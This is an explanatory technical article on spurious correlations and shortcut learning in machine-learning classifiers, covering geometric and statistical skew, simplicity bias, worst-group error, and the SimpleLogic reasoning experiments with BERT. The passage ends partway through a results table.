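# Spurious patterns in training data, out-of-distribution failure, and the effect of dataset size

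## What does it mean for a model to fail because of a spurious pattern?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Engineers build one by collecting labelled examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program, usually a neural network, until its answers fit the examples. Any such collection contains accidental patterns as well as the ones that matter for the task. A classifier fitted to an accidental pattern can label nearly every test example correctly while the pattern holds, then fail badly when it stops holding. Researchers mostly call such a pattern a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias among the other names for this field of study.

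The standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is an imagined collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can classify nearly all of these correctly by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then misclassify a cow on a sandy beach. The beach cow comes from real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), where a commercial recognition service labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

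### Features, shortcuts and distributions

The training distribution is the process that produces the training examples. Its regularities here include the habits of photographers as well as the look of the animals. A test is in-distribution (ID) if its examples come from the same process and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. Engineers usually create an ID test by setting aside a random part of the collection before training. ID accuracy and OOD accuracy are the shares of correct answers on the two tests, and the OOD drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

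The animal's shape is a core feature, a property of the input that determines the label in every distribution considered. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in training but not in every distribution the model is tested on. The correlation in the training data is real, since cows do stand on grass more often than on sand. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, so whether a correlation is spurious depends on which future tests one has in mind.

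A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution because it uses a spurious feature. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images made the same way, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the class. At least three rules fit the training images, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location. Nothing in the images marks shape as the intended rule, and no in-distribution test can distinguish the three. Whether a network can learn a shortcut also depends on its design. This network was fully connected, and the paper notes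 that a convolutional network, which scans for the same local patterns across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule.

A shortcut differs from overfitting because it still works on new examples from the same source as the training data, so it passes ordinary testing. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails on new ones from that source, which is how ordinary testing detects it.

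The field still lacks a unified formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature core if its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and spurious if that distribution changes. In pictures of cows, for example, the animal's shape is core, and a grass background is spurious if the share of cows standing on grass changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the spurious feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks in training, and must carry none at deployment. This excludes the grass background whenever shape alone determines the label, because the background then adds no information.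 Networks rely on backgrounds even in those cases, so the wider definition is more useful here.

A correlation in the data does not necessarily make the model faulty. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, distinguishes the correlations in a dataset from those a trained model uses, which may be only a small subset.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 photographs: 450 of cows on grass, 450 of camels on sand, 50 of cows on sand and 50 of camels on grass. The 900 examples in which the background agrees with the label are the majority group, and the other 100 are the minority group. The skew, *p*, is the majority group's share of the collection, here 0.9. With equal numbers of cows and camels, a skew of 0.5 would mean that the background carries no information about the animal.

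The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" scores 90% in distribution. If the test reverses the correlation completely, as the tests in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) do, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass. The rule then scores 0%, an OOD drop of 90 points. If the test instead puts half of each species on each background, the rule scores 50% and the drop is 40 points, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

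Real networks seldom follow so pure a rule. Write $a_{maj}$ and $a_{min}$ for a model's accuracy on new majority and minority examples. Then

$$\text{ID accuracy} = p\,a_{maj} + (1-p)\,a_{min}, \qquad \text{accuracy on the reversed test} = a_{min},$$

and the drop is $p\,(a_{maj} - a_{min})$. A network that gets every majority case right and 40% of minority cases scores 94% in distribution and 40% on the reversed test, a drop of 54 points. The skew enters this figure twice. It affects what the model learns, and it also sets the mix of the ID test, so two models with identical accuracy in each group will show different drops if their ID tests have different skews.

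Worst-group error avoids the second effect. It is the highest error rate in any group, where each group is one combination of label and spurious feature (four in this example). A rule that predicts from the background alone has a worst-group error of 100% at any skew.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the gap on real images. To make the Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They trained a standard network by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising the average loss over the training set, where the loss measures how wrong each answer is. The network reached 97.3% test accuracy on average but 60.0% in its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with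 hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images even in their worst group, but their accuracy on these rare cases did not carry over to new images.

### Two kinds of perturbed test

A test can depart from the training distribution in two quite different ways. It can keep inputs of a familiar kind and change which of them go with which label, as when cows move to sand and camels to grass. Or it can show a kind of input that never occurred in training, such as a cow on snow. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the former correlation shift and the latter diversity shift, and they give a measure for each. Let $z$ be a value of a feature that does not cause the label, with probability $P(z)$ in training and $Q(z)$ in the test. Let $\mathcal{S}$ contain the values that occur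 in only one of the two and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{div} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |P(z)-Q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{cor} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|P(y|z)-Q(y|z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. For the thousand photographs, the integrals become sums over backgrounds. Full reversal gives a correlation shift of 0.9 and a diversity shift of 0. A test set containing only snow scenes gives a correlation shift of 0 and a diversity shift of 1.

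Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits, is the best-known test of the reversed kind. The task is to classify digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and 10% of the test set. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test, where guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy far below chance on a two-way task suggests that a model is systematically wrong because it relies on a reversed shortcut, rather than guessing because it has no usable information.

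Using the colour helped in distribution, because no rule that ignored it could expect to beat 75%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves the same trade-off for a class of regression models, where some dependence on a spurious feature can lower the error on data drawn like the training data. The cow picture is more puzzling, since shape alone would be enough to identify the cow. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the network, can still make the network rely on the background, partly because its early steps follow whatever correlates with the label on average.

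Researchers still use reversed tests for text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants a cue that predicts the label more strongly in one training set than in the other, then tests only on examples where the cue predicts the wrong label.

Beery and colleagues provide a good example of failure on inputs unlike those seen in training. They used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of animals at those same locations on other days, and 41% at new ones. The backgrounds at the new locations were unfamiliar, but nobody had reversed the link between background and animal. The example is not perfectly clean, because each location had its own mix of species, so the old backgrounds carried some information about the animal.

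Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran both kinds of test on the same material. They trained six networks to classify faces by gender, with hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the pairing of hair colour and gender changed between training and test, average accuracy fell 71 points, from 99.1% to 28.3%. When the test faces had hair colours absent from training, it fell 10 points, from 97.9% to 87.8%. With coloured digits and five networks, the drops were 97 and 56 points respectively. The changed pairing did more damage in both cases, but an unfamiliar colour could also greatly reduce accuracy.

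A much larger comparison supports this ranking. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept the training sets equal in size and found that spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder than values that were unseen or only rare in training. The result does not depend on an extreme test, because their test set removed the correlation without reversing it, and they had left 1% of counterexamples in the training data.

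### Several ways to make a dataset smaller

Proportional shrinking keeps the same fraction of each group. Keeping one photograph in ten from the original thousand leaves 90 majority and 10 minority examples. The skew is still 0.9 and the background rule still scores 90%, but only ten pictures now contradict it. Subsampling instead keeps all 100 minority examples and deletes 800 from the majority, leaving 100 of each. The skew falls to 0.5 and the background rule scores 50%, no better than chance. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes subsampling as a remedy.

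Subsampling and proportional shrinking both reduce the amount of training data, but subsampling removes the correlation and keeps every counterexample, while proportional shrinking keeps the correlation and discards nine in ten counterexamples. So if subsampling improves OOD accuracy, that is no reason to expect the same from a dataset that is simply smaller.

A third operation removes only minority examples. In their spurious-correlation experiments, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, keep all the correlated examples and vary how many they draw from an uncorrelated distribution. Drawing fewer makes the training set both smaller and more skewed. They test total dataset size as a separate condition, where they shrink the set proportionally by limiting the number of examples from a fixed training distribution.

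| Training set | Majority | Minority | Total | Skew *p* | Distinct photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| Proportional shrinking | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Subsampling | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Cutting only the minority | 900 | 10 | 910 | 0.99 | 910 |
| Proportionally shrunk set, copied ten times | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 100 |

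The last row has the same size and skew as the original but a tenth of its variety, meaning the number of distinct animals, poses and scenes. Variety and the number of images can change independently. A camera trap takes up to five frames about a second apart, so deleting four of the five removes most of the files but little of the information. In one experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues increased the number of images without adding variety by duplicating 5,000 unique images until the training set held 455,000 examples.

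### What is in dispute

Skew may be necessary for the collapse, sufficient for it, or neither. If it is necessary, a model trained at *p* = 0.5 should avoid the collapse, and if it is sufficient, every strongly skewed dataset should cause it. A spurious correlation creates two imbalances in the training set, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that these are both necessary and sufficient for linear classifiers to fail on deliberately easy tasks. They do not extend this conclusion to deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect many other ways to fail.

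The other question is how dataset size affects the collapse. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. If most holiday photographs of cows show grass, collecting ten times as many will not change that. Ye and colleagues point out in their 2024 survey that when data are limited, several rules often fit equally well, and sampling noise can produce a correlation that the underlying process lacks. Shrinking a dataset could therefore worsen the failure or leave it much as it was. It could even reduce the failure if the deleted examples all come from the majority.

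## Why does training use a spurious feature when a reliable one is available?

Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks like the cow photographs, in which the core feature is enough to determine the label but the trained model uses the background anyway.

### A puzzle with four points

They reduced each cow or camel photograph to two numbers. The label $y$ is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The core feature $x_{core}$ equals $y$, and the spurious feature $x_{sp}$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The photographs fall on only four points, however many there are. A linear classifier computes $h = w_{core}x_{core} + w_{sp}x_{sp}$ and predicts "cow" when $h$ is positive. Many choices of weights make $y \cdot h$ at least 1 on every training point. Of these, the max-margin classifier uses the weights with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

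On the four points, that requirement becomes

$$w_{core} + w_{sp} \ge 1 \ \text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{core} - w_{sp} \ge 1 \ \text{(minority)}.$$

Any nonzero $w_{sp}$ makes one of the two constraints harder to satisfy, and $w_{core}$ then has to grow to compensate. The smallest-norm solution is $w_{core} = 1$ and $w_{sp} = 0$, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background. The skew *p* does not enter the calculation, because a single cow on sand constrains the classifier as much as a thousand would.

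Yet the same kind of classifier, a max-margin linear one, fails on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues converted handwritten digits into random features, using enough of them for a linear classifier to separate low digits from high ones perfectly. They then added one number to represent the background colour. This number matched the label with probability *p* in training and never in the test. As *p* rose from 0.5 to 1, the max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. The result was similar for two classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

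To find the cause, they excluded the more obvious explanations. They call a task "easy to learn" if it meets five constraints:

1. The core feature determines the label perfectly.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in training and test, so the test does not contain, say, more half-hidden cows.
3. Among examples with the same label, the core and spurious features are independent. Knowing that a cow stands on grass tells you nothing more about its shape.
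4. The spurious feature takes only two values in training. This excludes cases where hundreds of weak cues add up to a perfect one.
5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates of the input, so a classifier can use one without picking up the other.

Breaking any one of these five constraints is enough to make a max-margin classifier fail, for a reason specific to that constraint. The classifier also fails on the digit task, which satisfies all five, so that failure must have another cause.

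### Geometric skew

Every cow in the four-point dataset has the same core feature, so another cow gives the classifier nothing new to fit. Real cows differ, so each new photograph adds a constraint on the classifier. Extra constraints can never reduce the norm that a classifier needs, and in the digit and CIFAR-10 data the required norm kept growing as Nagarajan and colleagues added training points. They do not prove that it must grow, but they guess that it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder images.

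Let $\|w_{all}\|$ be the smallest norm that fits the whole training set using core features only, and $\|w_{min}\|$ the smallest that fits just the minority group. When the minority is small, $\|w_{min}\|$ can be much smaller than $\|w_{all}\|$, and this gap is the geometric skew. It gives the classifier two ways to fit the data:

- It can use core features for everything, at a cost of $\|w_{all}\|$.
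- It can set $w_{sp} = 1$, which already gives every majority example an output of 1 in the right direction. The same weight pushes every minority example by 1 in the wrong direction, so the core features must supply 2 there, at a cost of $2\|w_{min}\|$. The total norm is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{min}\|^2}$.

Suppose $\|w_{all}\|$ is 10. If $\|w_{min}\|$ is 0.4, the shortcut solution costs about 1.3 instead of 10. If $\|w_{min}\|$ is 9, it costs about 18, and core features alone are cheaper. (The minority's core weights must also avoid misclassifying the majority. This raises the norm a little in principle, but made little difference in the image data.)

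The max-margin classifier can also mix the two solutions, and the theorem bounds how much of the shortcut ends up in the mixture. With $r = \|w_{min}\| / \|w_{all}\|$, and leaving out small correction terms,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{sp} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

For $r = 0.04$, the spurious weight is at least $1 - 2(0.2) = 0.6$. If a cow on grass has an output of exactly 1, the minimum the classifier must reach, moving it to sand lowers the output by twice the spurious weight, or at least 1.2. The output is then at most −0.2, and the classifier labels the cow a camel. For $r = 0.9$, the spurious weight is at most 0.11, so the same move leaves an output of at least 0.78, and the classifier still labels it a cow.

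The bounds are loose. The lower bound is positive only when $r$ is below a quarter, and the upper bound is below 1 only when $r$ exceeds a half, so they are of little use between those values. Nagarajan and colleagues did not aim for tight bounds. When the norms are large, their proof supports the stronger lower bound $1 - 2r$, which gives 0.92 for the first example.

The theorem also resolves the puzzle, because both norms equal 1 on the four points, so $r = 1$ and the upper bound forces $w_{sp}$ to 0. The skew $p$ affects the max-margin classifier only through $r$. As $p$ approaches 1, the minority group disappears, $r$ falls towards 0 and the spurious weight approaches 1. But two datasets with the same $p$ can have different values of $r$, because $r$ also depends on how varied the minority examples are and on the total number of examples, which a later section discusses.

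Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear max-margin classifier to predict whether people's level of obesity was high or low from records of their habits and physical condition. In the original data, using public transport was almost unrelated to the label, and the classifier got every test case right. They then drew a biased training set in which transport use matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A classifier trained on this set scored 99.5% on test cases where transport use matched the label and 57.2% where it did not. The norm needed to fit the data using the other features again rose with the number of people.

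The argument is only an analogy for deep networks, which have no equally clear notion of margin. Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines across CIFAR-10 images in ten patterns, one for each class. Half of the training images carried the pattern of their own class, and the rest carried a different one chosen at random. A ResNet, a standard deep network for images, lost at least 10 points of accuracy when the lines no longer predicted the class. They also measured how far a network's weights moved from their starting values, as a stand-in for the norm, and found that the weights moved further when there were more images to fit. They extend the same reasoning to a cats-and-dogs experiment in which colour does not correlate with the label.

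### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, a model can rely on the background because training stops too early. Under certain conditions, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the max-margin solution, but only in the limit of infinite training time. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, on the four points, the spurious weight was still a noticeable share of the total after long training, and the share was larger for larger *p*.

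Training starts using the spurious feature in the first few steps because the feature matches the label in most examples. Suppose the loss on each example is $e^{-y h}$, which is large for wrong answers and shrinks as the output $h$ moves in the right direction. Each example pushes the weights along $y \cdot x$, with a strength equal to its current loss. At the start, all weights are zero and every loss is 1, so the overall push is the average of $y \cdot x$ over the examples. The push on the core weight is 1. On the spurious weight, the majority contributes $+p$ and the minority $-(1-p)$, for a total of $2p - 1$. At *p* = 0.9, the spurious weight starts growing at 80% of the speed of the core weight.

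Majority examples soon have lower losses than minority examples, because both features help them, so they push less. The spurious weight levels off when the two groups' pushes balance, at

$$w_{sp} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 1.1 for *p* = 0.9. In this simple case it never comes back down. The core weight continues to grow, but only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). What shrinks is the spurious weight's share, and it shrinks very slowly.

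Nagarajan and colleagues prove that something similar holds in every easy-to-learn task without a geometric skew. The ratio of the spurious to the core contribution is at most

$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}$$

up to a constant factor. They also prove a lower bound that falls at the same $1/\ln t$ rate, so the slowness is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Both bounds are zero at *p* = 0.5. The table gives the upper bound at *p* = 0.9 with the constant set to 1, next to the exact ratios for the four points, calculated from their solution.

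| Training time $t$ | Upper bound, *p* = 0.9 | Exact ratio, *p* = 0.9 | Exact ratio, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Halving the bound requires squaring the training time $t$. With the step size of 0.001 that Nagarajan and colleagues used in their four-point experiment, reaching $t$ = 10,000 already takes ten million steps.

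At a ratio of 0.26, the classifier still gets all four points right, including the minority, because the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight. Errors appear when the spurious feature is stronger in the test than in training (nearly four times as strong, at this ratio) or when the core feature is weaker. The accuracy lost to statistical skew therefore depends on the test data.

### Separating the two skews by duplication

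A skewed collection of real images is likely to have both skews, so a drop in accuracy does not show which one caused it. Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews by copying images. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, adding an extra image channel with all its pixels either on or off. This spurious signal agreed with the label in one version and disagreed in the other. These 60,000 images have neither skew, because the two groups are equal in size and contain the same digits.

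They then added copies of majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority by ten to one, for 330,000 images in total. A copy is the same data point as its original, so it adds no constraint and leaves the geometry unchanged. The two training sets therefore differ only in statistical skew. The network trained on the duplicated set was less accurate when they changed the strength of the signal or its correlation with the label. A ResNet showed the same pattern when trained on a dataset built in the same way from CIFAR-10 images with coloured lines.

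This is good evidence that the statistical skew matters in deep networks, where the theorem does not strictly apply. But the ResNet trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 set, which had neither skew, was still not completely robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to how neural networks learn.

The two skews also need different fixes. Showing minority images more often during training cancels the statistical skew but, by the same logic as the duplication experiment, leaves the geometric skew in place. Nagarajan and colleagues propose countering the geometric skew by changing the objective to require a larger margin for minority examples than for majority examples.

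### Is the preference for wide margins at fault?

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes shortcut learning to margin maximisation. It analyses a linear task in which one feature determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. Ordinary training still produces a model that depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature, because the shortcut widens the margin. The paper proposes a loss function that favours equal margins on all examples over the widest possible ones. The four points show why this could work. The margin is $w_{core} + w_{sp}$ for the majority and $w_{core} - w_{sp}$ for the minority, so the two are equal only when $w_{sp}$ is zero. Losses of this kind reduced shortcut learning on various image and language tasks.

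Regression theory supports the idea that the pressure towards small weights is part of the reason models use spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies linear regression in which the target depends only on core features, plus noise. With enough data and no penalty on large weights, the fitted model does not, on average, depend on the spurious feature. Adding a penalty creates a dependence, which grows with the penalty until the penalty is strong enough to flatten the model's output. Neural networks show the dependence even without an explicit penalty. The paper's explanation is that a model with far more parameters than examples can behave like a smaller model with a penalty. It proves this for a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed.

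### Simplicity bias

Both skews arise even when the core feature is simple enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes with it. A cow's shape, however, is much harder to compute from pixels than the colour of the ground. Training tends to learn the simpler of two predictive features first, and sometimes learns only that one, a tendency called simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

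They then built datasets in which one coordinate was simple, the others were complex, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some coordinates among the test examples. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect on accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. Networks reached 100% accuracy when the simple coordinate was removed, so they could learn the complex ones.

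The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit and ignored the photograph. One of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The two skews do not predict this result. Both halves of every MNIST-CIFAR example match the label, so there is no minority group, and a max-margin classifier would generally put some weight on both halves. The skews also do not predict which of two perfectly predictive features a network will ignore. Simplicity bias can also lower in-distribution accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate only 95% predictive and left the complex ones perfectly predictive, the networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on ordinary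 test data.

In the geometric skew, a classifier uses the shortcut because that widens the margin, but Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn to use only the simple coordinate even though using both would give a much wider margin. These results are compatible because the first describes a linear classifier trained indefinitely, and the second describes a nonlinear network trained for a fixed number of steps. Neither result is a general explanation, though. Simplicity bias, for example, cannot explain the digit task with random features, where a linear boundary on the core features was already enough.

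Extending the results from these datasets to ordinary photographs also depends on a hypothesis, which Shah and colleagues state explicitly, that spurious features in real data tend to be the simple ones. This is plausible for grass and sand but hard to check in general, partly because researchers do not agree on a measure of simplicity.

### How skew and simplicity combine

Later theoretical work combines the two accounts by tracking both features through the early steps of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network, which at first behaves almost like a linear model. In that phase, the core feature's contribution to the output for a class grows in proportion to the feature's squared strength times the fraction of training examples in that class. The spurious feature's contribution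 grows in proportion to its squared strength times the fraction of training examples that pair it with that class minus the fraction that pair it with the other class.

The collection of a thousand photographs with *p* = 0.9 has 500 cows. Grass appears behind 450 cows and 50 camels, a difference of 400. If grass and cow shape are equally strong signals, the contribution of grass grows 400/500, or 80%, as fast as that of shape. This ratio is the $2p - 1$ in the statistical skew. The contribution of grass grows faster than that of shape once the squared strength of grass is more than 1.25 times that of shape.

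Yang and colleagues define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its variation across examples divided by its strength, and call a feature simpler when this ratio is lower. If the spurious feature's ratio is much lower than the core feature's and the minority group is very small, the network's output on majority examples becomes almost independent of the core feature. The network has already fitted those examples using the spurious feature, so little error remains that learning the core feature could reduce.

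Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, obtained a sharper condition for a small convolutional network. Writing $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ for the strengths of the core and spurious features, the network learns the spurious feature first when

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2p - 1).$$

The spurious feature needs to be only about 8% stronger than the core feature at *p* = 0.9, but about 71% stronger at *p* = 0.6. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly despite the imbalance, and at *p* = 0.5 training does not push the network toward the spurious feature. The cubes come from the particular network chosen for the analysis, so the percentages should not be applied to real networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form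 without the cubes, using an approximation that suits very wide networks.

The analysis by Deng and colleagues also suggests why the preference can be so extreme. In their network, a feature's weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small early lead becomes very large. By the time the network has learned the spurious feature, the core feature's weight has barely moved from its random starting value, so the network predicts from the background alone.

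### Corrections from 2026

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) disputes the idea that a preference for simple features always makes shortcuts worse. It compares ordinary stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer and faster training procedure. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. In the paper's image experiments, networks learned to classify handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached higher accuracy on digits without the pixel, because it learned the digit shapes first. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better on this test. In one setting, the final model trained by gradient descent relied mainly on the digit and the one trained by Muon mainly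 on the pixel, although the training data were identical. Whether a model uses a shortcut therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the dataset.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines MNIST-CIFAR. When it treats the strongest directions in a network's spectrum as the network's most important features, it finds networks that do use the photographs. If this finding holds, the total neglect that Shah and colleagues observed comes from the standard way of training and reading out a network, not from a fixed limit on what networks can learn from such data.

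Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account, in which training picks the rule that gives the shortest total description of the data. For $N$ examples, the cost of a rule is

$$\text{bits to describe the rule} \;+\; N \times \text{extra bits per label that the rule fails to predict}.$$

A rule based on the background is shorter than one based on shape but leaves more labels unexplained. Which rule gives the shorter total description of the labels depends on the rules' lengths, how well they predict, and the number of examples, so better predictions can outweigh extra length. Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from how quickly a network learns it when no other feature is informative.

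In this account, simplicity bias protects against spurious features that are complicated. Marty and colleagues tested this with digits that carried both a colour and a watermark. The colour was a simple but less reliable cue. The watermark predicted the label very well in training, but a network had to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns to use it. Networks relied on the digit's shape for as long as the watermark rule was too complicated, and a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, so it predicts abrupt switches, but real networks switched gradually and used both features for a while.

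## What happens on synthetic reasoning tasks with a known surface pattern?

In a synthetic task, a program generates every example and a known procedure computes the correct label. This removes much of the doubt that experiments on photographs leave about what the network should have learned and which incidental details it used instead, since nobody can write down the exact rule that separates a cow from a camel in a photograph. Experimenters can measure how well a surface pattern predicts the label, or add a pattern of their own at a chosen strength. They can sometimes also prove that the network is able to represent the correct rule, which rules out one explanation for failure.

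In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did all of this except plant the surface pattern. They trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, on logic puzzles written in very simple English.

### Puzzles about Alice

Each puzzle in the SimpleLogic collection consists of some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. In one puzzle, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, there are more than sixty rules, and the query is whether she is dull. The label is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False otherwise. The adjectives come from a fixed list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the label. A puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives and at most four times as many rules, and each rule has one to three conditions.

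Forward chaining solves every such puzzle. This procedure starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. For the puzzle above, the first round adds tame, hypocritical and homely. The rule "if tame, then friendly" adds friendly in the second round, and "if friendly, then dull" adds dull in the third. The label is therefore True and the reasoning depth is 3, the number of steps in the shortest proof. For a False query, the depth is how far one must search before every possible proof has failed. SimpleLogic puzzles have depths from 0 to 6.

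Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can carry out forward chaining by choosing its parameters by hand. The first layer converts each rule into a list of numbers with three slots for conditions and one for the conclusion. Rules with fewer conditions get fillers that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all fillers. Each of the following layers performs one round of chaining. BERT is a transformer, a network whose attention mechanism copies information between positions in a text. Here, attention looks up whether any rule has already established a given condition. It returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if so, and between 0 and 0.2 if not. With $s$ as the sum of the three values for a rule, the layer then computes

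$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3) - \max(0,\,s-2.4)\big].$$

If all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion becomes true. If any condition fails, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0.

A network with $n$ layers can handle $n-2$ reasoning steps in this way, so the standard BERT, which has twelve layers, can handle ten. Zhang and colleagues built the network, and it solved every puzzle up to depth 10. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will produce them.

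### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

To train BERT, Zhang and colleagues needed a way to draw puzzles at random. Giving every possible puzzle the same chance would be useless, because over 99.99% of the sample would have exactly 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They wrote two samplers instead:

- **Rule-Priority (RP)** chooses the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a random query, and computes its label by forward chaining.
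- **Label-Priority (LP)** works in the opposite order. It first marks each adjective as true or false, then generates facts and rules that agree with those marks.

The RP and LP samplers can each produce any SimpleLogic puzzle, and forward chaining gives the right answer for both. Switching samplers changes only how often each kind of puzzle appears. But a finite sample covers only a tiny part of the space of puzzles, so puzzles that are common under LP may be almost absent from an RP training set.

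Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 puzzles at each depth from each sampler, for a total of 560,000 per dataset, and set some aside for testing. The 2023 conference version of *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* gives 280,000 per dataset but the same accuracies. The table shows test accuracy in percent. LP* is a slightly altered version of LP, explained below.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
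|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
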